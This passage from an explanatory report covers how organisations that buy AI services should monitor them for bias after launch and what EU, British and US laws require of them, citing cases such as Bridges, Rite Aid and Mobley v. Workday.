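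An integrator should test the human reviewers as well as the software. Police inspectors found that some officers treated a possible match from a face search as more than a lead, although the Home Office had told Wilding and Boffey that humans are involved at every step. The integrator can hide the score for a random half of flagged comments and check whether reviewers overturn more wrongful flags when the score is hidden. It can also add harmless comments with high scores to the review queue. If reviewers uphold many of those flags, they should record their own decision before seeing the score, and they may need more time per comment.

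### After launch

For every decision, the integrator should log the score, threshold, action, reviewer's verdict and result of any appeal, along with the service's version if the provider discloses it. Without these records, it can't tell whether a rise in complaints comes from a new model, a new setting or a change in what readers write. It should compare groups again whenever its fixed test comments get different scores or it changes its own software.

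Wrongful flags are much easier to find in live records than misses. Essex can count its four false alerts, but it doesn't know how many wanted people walked past unnoticed. When the force replayed footage from one deployment at a threshold of 40, the system picked out four more people who appeared to be on the watchlist. The newspaper has the same problem. If Amazon's service misses 16 hateful comments among about 9,080 that it doesn't flag, a random sample of 500 unflagged comments will contain about one. The newspaper can find misses more efficiently by checking comments just below the threshold, following up readers' reports and planting known examples, as the Cambridge researchers did with actors.

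Appeals should go to someone who didn't make the decision and can reverse it. The notice to the reader should identify the comment and explain how to challenge its removal. Appeal records help find repeated mistakes, but they are a poor measure of gaps between groups, because people who expect unfair treatment may not appeal. Raman and colleagues make a related point about incident reports, which depend on people realising that a system has harmed them.

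The integrator should also decide in advance what would make it stop using the service. Essex Police paused its cameras in August 2025 after three false alerts in nine days. One came from a tiny image that the system should have rejected, and another scored 75, so a slightly higher threshold wouldn't have prevented either. The force raised the minimum image sizes instead and plans to review alerts and outcomes by age, gender and ethnicity every quarter.

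An integrator can stop using a service more easily if it has a fallback. A newspaper could have moderators approve every comment for a while, or close comments on the stories that attract the most abuse. The newspaper needs such a plan even if the service passes every test, because the provider may withdraw the service, as Jigsaw is doing with Perspective. Written limits can also help an integrator keep to a decision under pressure. Britain's police chiefs might have kept their higher face-search threshold for longer than a month if they had agreed beforehand how much bias they would accept and how many leads they would give up to avoid more.

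## What the law requires of integrators

An organisation that buys AI from another company usually can't escape liability for discrimination by blaming that company. Laws differ more on whether the organisation must test the service before using it. For example, New York City requires a published audit of hiring software, while Colorado's new law requires notices, records and human review instead.

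### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act calls integrators "deployers", and most of the duties it gives them apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that filters job applications, rates people's creditworthiness or identifies people at a distance by their faces. Comment moderation and ordinary transcription are not classed as high-risk. A newspaper that buys a moderation service therefore has few duties under the Act beyond helping its staff understand AI.

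The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and face search, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, none of the high-risk duties described below is binding yet.

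Even after those dates, the rules will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private employer could therefore keep using unchanged hiring software for years without taking on the new duties. Online services are frequently updated, so whether the rules apply will largely depend on which updates count as significant. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on modified systems and on how providers and integrators share responsibility.

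The provider must examine its data for bias and write instructions for the integrator. In the European Commission's online text of the Act, *Article 13* requires these instructions to state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce it and, "when appropriate", its performance for specific groups. A provider could use that phrase to justify publishing only an overall figure, though that would be hard to defend for face search, where large gaps between groups are well documented.

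The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the integrator must do:

- follow the provider's instructions and give human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, and stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
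- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them;
- tell people that it is using the system to make or help make decisions about them.

Nothing on this list requires the integrator to measure error rates by group. An employer could follow every instruction and still not know whether the software rejects more women than men. The employer would still be liable under national equality laws, which EU directives require. These laws forbid unjustified indirect discrimination in hiring, whether or not the employer built the software.

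Police face stricter rules for searches like the British ones described earlier. A police force in the EU will have to document each search in the police file and report its use of these searches every year. It will need approval from a judge or other authority within 48 hours for a targeted search for a suspect. The exception is when it is first identifying a possible suspect from verifiable facts. A match alone can't justify a decision that harms someone's legal position.

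### The fundamental-rights assessment

Some integrators must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Ordinary private employers don't have to do the assessment.

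The assessment describes how and how often the organisation will use the system, which groups it could harm, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The organisation sends the results to the regulator and must update the assessment when circumstances change. The organisation can rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case or on one the provider has done.

This assessment is useful preparation for an audit, but it doesn't replace one. A hospital could write that its software may underestimate the needs of migrants without finding out whether it does. The list in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, an unofficial copy of the penalty rules, includes the duties in Article 26 but not those in Article 27, so any penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law.

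The maximum fine for breaches on the list is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. A large employer with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million, and a small one with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000.

### When the integrator becomes the provider

An integrator can take on all of a provider's duties without building a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when the integrator puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

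An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applications, for example, changes the chatbot's purpose to recruitment and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The employer must then manage the system's risks, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

The company that sold the original system must cooperate, which since the 2026 amendments includes supplying technical documents, disclosing known limitations and "failure modes", and giving access for testing where relevant. But it does not have to do any of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a clause in the terms of service could leave the employer with a provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to meet them. An integrator should check for this clause before building anything.

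A company that supplies a component for a high-risk system must also sign a written agreement on the information and technical access it will give. Neither rule overrides trade secrets, but under both, the original company can't ignore its customer. Breaching either rule can lead to the fines above.

Providers can also be responsible under EU data protection law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. But an integrator in the EU still can't pass on its own duties by buying a service from someone else.

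### Permission to test with sensitive data

Auditors need group labels, but European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments, made testing easier by letting integrators use such data to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. It explicitly creates no obligation for integrators to look for bias.

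To use the data, the integrator must limit who can see them, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. It can't send the data to other parties or give them access. This protects the people in the dataset, but it could make it hard to hire an outside auditor. An auditor could instead write a test that the integrator runs on its own computers, and see only the totals for each group.

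### Moderation and the Digital Services Act

Comment moderation falls mainly under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. Its Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data held by very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern "systemic risks", which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A national regulator vets the researchers and sends their request to the platform. Detailed rules for this access took effect in October 2025.

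A company that only sells moderation scores to other websites isn't a platform, because it doesn't publish or spread users' posts. Google runs several very large platforms, but the moderation service it sells to newspapers is a separate product. Researchers therefore probably can't use Article 40 to obtain the service's training data or error rates. If a very large platform bought the service, researchers could ask that platform for its records, but the platform might not have the information they want.

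A newspaper's comment section is also unlikely to count as a platform. The Act's introductory text gives it as an example of a minor feature that may not turn a news site into one. A website that hosts readers' comments must still generally give reasons for removing one and say whether it used automated tools. This helps a reader challenge a removal, but it doesn't show whether the service removes harmless comments about Muslims more often than harmless comments about Christians.

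The largest platforms must assess their own risks and pay for independent yearly audits. When such a platform contains an AI system, the EU will start from those assessments and audits when it checks the system under the AI Act. Moderation services that sell to thousands of smaller sites get no comparable scrutiny, although their mistakes may affect just as many people.

### Britain: public bodies must find out

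British public bodies can't blame the provider for an AI service's unequal effects, because of the Court of Appeal's decision in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Between 2017 and 2019, South Wales Police used face recognition cameras in public places to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The force scanned Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, twice, once while he was at a protest. He lost in the High Court but won on appeal.

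Public authorities have a duty under the Equality Act 2010 to consider how their decisions affect equality. The judges found that the force breached this duty because it had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent checks, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. They didn't find that the software was biased. The Law Gazette reports that the breach covered the period before the force first used the software as well as later deployments.

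South Wales Police had no access to the manufacturer's information, according to *Bridges v South Wales Police* (Goulding, 2021), slides by a lawyer at the campaign group Liberty. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal accepted that this might be understandable but said it didn't release the force from its own duty. The court held that an authority can't delegate that duty and must usually obtain the relevant material if it isn't already available.

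In *Proving algorithmic discrimination*, Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020) see the Bridges case as a question of whether the government or the person affected should have to test a government algorithm. The answer matters because a passer-by can't run the software on thousands of faces. Bridges didn't have to prove that the software failed women or Black people more often.

The duty requires an authority to consider the evidence rigorously, but the authority can then decide how much weight to give it. Police chiefs could meet the duty and keep using software with a known gap if they had examined the gap properly and had good reasons, although a separate claim for discrimination might still succeed. The duty continues after launch, so a force can't rely forever on a test of an old version. Courts can declare the use unlawful, but breaching the duty carries no fine.

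Private companies don't have this duty unless they carry out public functions. A shop or employer can be liable for indirect discrimination, but no general British law requires either to test an AI service before using it.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced stricter rules. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog, a legal code of practice for police, and rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. If a force broke the rules, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop it from using the technology. Shops and other businesses that use facial recognition against crime would get a separate code.

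The announcement gives no date for the new laws, so for now the duty in *Bridges* remains the main reason for a force to test. If the new requirement lets testers report results for age, gender and race separately, without combining them, it could miss a gap like the one for Black women in the police face-search software.

### The United States: the Rite Aid order

The United States has no general law on testing AI for bias, but regulators have applied older laws. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition unfairly. Hundreds of its stores used the technology between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused some customers after false matches.

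Rite Aid had bought the software from two companies. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid didn't ask either company whether the software had been tested for accuracy, and didn't test it before or after launch. One supplier's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy, but the FTC still treated the missing checks as Rite Aid's failure.

The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security in its stores, but imposed no fine. It also required the company to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms built from them. Before using a similar system after the ban, Rite Aid would have to test it under realistic conditions and check for differences by race, sex, age and disability.

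The FTC's order against Rite Aid was a settlement, so it binds only Rite Aid, which closed its last stores in 2025. It is still the clearest American example of a regulator holding an integrator responsible for failing to test a third-party service. The FTC may not always act the same way, because its priorities change with its leadership.

### Can an applicant sue the provider?

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can be liable for a hiring method that disadvantages a racial group or one sex, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this disparate impact. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, but it still loses if the applicant shows that the employer refused an equally good, less discriminatory alternative.

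Integrators cannot defend a discriminatory practice on the grounds that they bought it from another company. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) said so in its 2023 guidance on hiring software, though it removed that guidance from its website in January 2025.

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether the provider can be liable too. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools had helped employers reject him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. Workday argued that it wasn't his employer. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024).

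Under this theory, a software company is doing the employer's job if it screens people out, because employers traditionally did that themselves, but not if it only stores applications. Workday objected that Congress had written separate rules for employment agencies, which find workers for employers. The judge replied that those rules cover different conduct, as Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* explains, so a company can be liable as an agent even if it isn't an employment agency.

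In May 2025 the judge also let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. By June, the judge was considering whether Workday could also be liable under California law.

Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that the court found only that Mobley's complaint adequately alleged that Workday was an agent. That ruling didn't decide whether the software had discriminated. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, makes the decision sound more final than it was by reporting that the judge has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer.

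Dunham also quotes Sarah Bana, one of the pymetrics researchers, as saying that "the legal exposure sits with the hiring firm, not the vendor". If Mobley's theory succeeds, both will be exposed. An employer can require the vendor by contract to pay some of its legal costs, but a rejected applicant can still sue the employer.

A 1991 amendment to Title VII limits how an employer can close a gap it finds. It bans setting different pass marks or adjusting scores in employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The employer therefore cannot use the separate thresholds that might help a moderation service, but it can look for a different test, change which skills the software measures, or stop using the software.

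### Federal retreat

President Donald Trump issued an executive order in April 2025 against disparate-impact claims. The order aims to "eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability in all contexts" and directs agencies to make enforcing it a low priority, including under Title VII (Chang, 2026). The EEOC also planned to withdraw the parts of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so applicants can still sue. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting the argument that Workday could be liable, but a future plaintiff like Mobley probably can't expect the same help. *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, predicts fewer federal cases and more private and state ones. New York and New Jersey have recently adopted their own disparate-impact rules, according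 to Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*.

The federal government has also turned against state AI laws. In a further order in December 2025, it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws it considered too burdensome. The order cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as an example. This order can't cancel a state law either. Only a court or Congress can do that, so integrators should keep complying with state rules unless one of them does.

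### New York City's hiring audits

New York City comes closest to requiring the kind of audit described earlier. Since July 2023, employers there can use software to substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

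The provider can arrange the audit so that each customer doesn't have to pay for its own, but the employer remains responsible for complying. The law doesn't set a minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 for Black women and continue to use the software, although the published figure might help someone sue. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

Few employers seem to comply. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit summaries from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that a human made the real decision. An outsider can't tell which, and an employer can avoid publishing a poor result by deciding that the law doesn't apply to it.

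Enforcement has done little to change this. The city mostly waits for complaints, but candidates rarely know that software has rejected them. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city had received only two complaints in about two years. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Fines start at $500 and rise to as much as $1,500 for later violations. Each day counts separately, so the fines for a long violation could add up.

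### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the country's first broad state AI law in 2024. It would have required integrators to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a narrower law that removes that duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new law focuses on transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

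Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as hiring. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, and the state's attorney general must issue detailed rules on disclosure by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay the law. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* reports that the law protects applicants who live in Colorado, so employers elsewhere may have to comply too.

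Under Colorado's new law, a rejected applicant should learn more about the software's role than before. But notices about individual decisions don't show whether the software rejects one group more often. The new law doesn't require employers to test for this, but Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, so an employer that does no testing is taking a risk.

California gives employers a stronger reason to test hiring tools for bias, though it doesn't require them to. Regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law covers automated hiring tools, and require employers to keep related records for four years. In a discrimination case, the court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. Good testing can therefore help an employer's defence, but results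 showing a problem that the employer ignored can be used against it.

California also makes it easier to sue a provider. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a business acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for discrimination if it has at least five employees. The defendants ran medical screenings of job applicants, but a company that screens applications with software could fall under the same rule. From 1 January 2027, separate state privacy rules will require larger businesses to give notice of automated decisions and, in many cases, a way to opt out.

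### Tools that guide patient care

Hospitals, clinics and insurers that take federal health funding must follow a 2024 rule on "patient care decision support tools". The rule covers software that helps diagnose patients or allocate care, as well as simple paper formulas. Since 1 May 2025, these organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

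The duty falls on the organisation treating or insuring the patient, and usually not on a company that only sells the software. When regulators judge whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, they can consider its size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer told it about possible discrimination. A small clinic that received no warning from the developer would have a better excuse than a large hospital that ignored one.

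A hospital that checks only for sensitive inputs can miss serious bias. The cost-predicting software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, for example, disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still cover such a tool.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) use this example in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* to argue that auditors should ask who chose the target and what alternatives they considered. They are right that an audit can give a badly chosen target undeserved authority. Most of the rules in this section barely address the choice of target.

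### The rules compared

The last column gives the main consequence for an integrator that breaks the rule.

| Rule | Who must test | Groups | Evidence | Publication | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Provider; the integrator monitors | Specific groups "when appropriate" | Accuracy figures; some integrators assess effects on rights | Figures go to integrators, not the public | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
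| British equality duty | Public authority | Race, sex and other protected characteristics | Enough to judge the risk | No duty to publish the test | Court can declare the use unlawful |
| FTC's Rite Aid order | Rite Aid, before any later use | Race, sex, age, disability and others | Tests under realistic conditions | No public report | Court penalties for breaking the order |
| Title VII | Nobody, but untested tools are a legal risk | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Effect of a particular hiring practice | None | Back pay and court orders |
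| New York City | Employer, using an independent auditor | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations | Impact ratios from the past year | Summary on a website | $500 to $1,500 per violation |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Nobody | None specified for testing | Notices and records | Notice to people affected | Action by the attorney general |
| California employment rules | Nobody, but tests count in court | All groups the state protects | Quality, date and results of tests | None | Damages and court orders |
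| US health-care rule | Nobody; hospitals and insurers must look for risky tools | Race, colour, national origin, sex, age, disability | "Reasonable efforts" | None | Possible loss of federal funding |

### Where one pooled test is enough

New York City's rule is the easiest to satisfy with a single pooled test. An auditor can combine records from many employers and jobs, and an employer can use the result if it contributed its own data or has never used the software. The audit must break down results by race and sex, but not by employer or job. Pooling can hide disparities, as in the pymetrics records, where the pooled rates passed the four-fifths rule even though many individual positions failed it.

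Passing that audit gives an employer little protection under federal law. Dunham notes that courts assess adverse impact separately for each position. An employer could meet the city's requirement with a pooled ratio of 0.90 and still lose a Title VII case over a job with a ratio of 0.60. Employers should therefore ask the provider for results for their own jobs, even though the city doesn't require those results.

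The AI Act may also allow a provider to report one performance figure pooled across groups and customers. The provider must examine its data for bias, but its instructions for use need to show performance by group only "when appropriate", and the Act does not require them to show it for each customer. An integrator that monitors only what the instructions mention could comply without comparing groups among its own applicants.

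A shared test should often be acceptable under the British duty. If 40 police forces use the same software at the same threshold, each force has little reason to photograph hundreds of volunteers for its own test. A force that uses a different threshold or poorer images would need further evidence, because *Bridges* requires an authority to consider the likely effect of its own decision.

### The objections of cost and access

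Lawmakers have taken the burden of these rules seriously. The EU cited a heavier-than-expected compliance burden as a reason for amending its AI Act. In Colorado, Robert Rodriguez, the state senator who sponsored the 2024 law, told CBS News (2026) that it "was pretty aggressive". A small company may also have too few applicants or comments to measure a gap accurately, so a strict testing duty could make it pay for a report whose only finding is "insufficient information".

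This is a good reason for integrators to share the work with the provider, but not to skip it. If the provider runs the expensive tests once for all its customers, each integrator needs to run only a smaller check on its own cases. For a newspaper, most of the cost of that check is labelling comments, which it can spread over a year.

The burden should also match the possible harm. It is reasonable to expect more testing from a police force that may arrest someone than from a gardening forum that may delay a comment. The AI Act does this by limiting most duties to high-risk uses, though it leaves moderation almost entirely to other laws.

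Contrary to the second objection, an integrator can test a service even if the provider hides its model and training data. With black-box access, patients' outcomes and reliable labels, a hospital can measure whether the software underestimates some patients' needs more than others'. It may have no way to learn why, but if the gap is large, it can still change its threshold, send more cases to a doctor or stop using the software.

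Integrators can get access most easily before they sign a contract. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies demand documentation, change logs, incident reports and independent testing, and private integrators could ask for the same. A small newspaper has little bargaining power with Google, but a group of newspapers or a national police purchaser has much more. If the provider refuses, a public authority in Britain still has to find the evidence elsewhere or risk a ruling like the one against South Wales Police.
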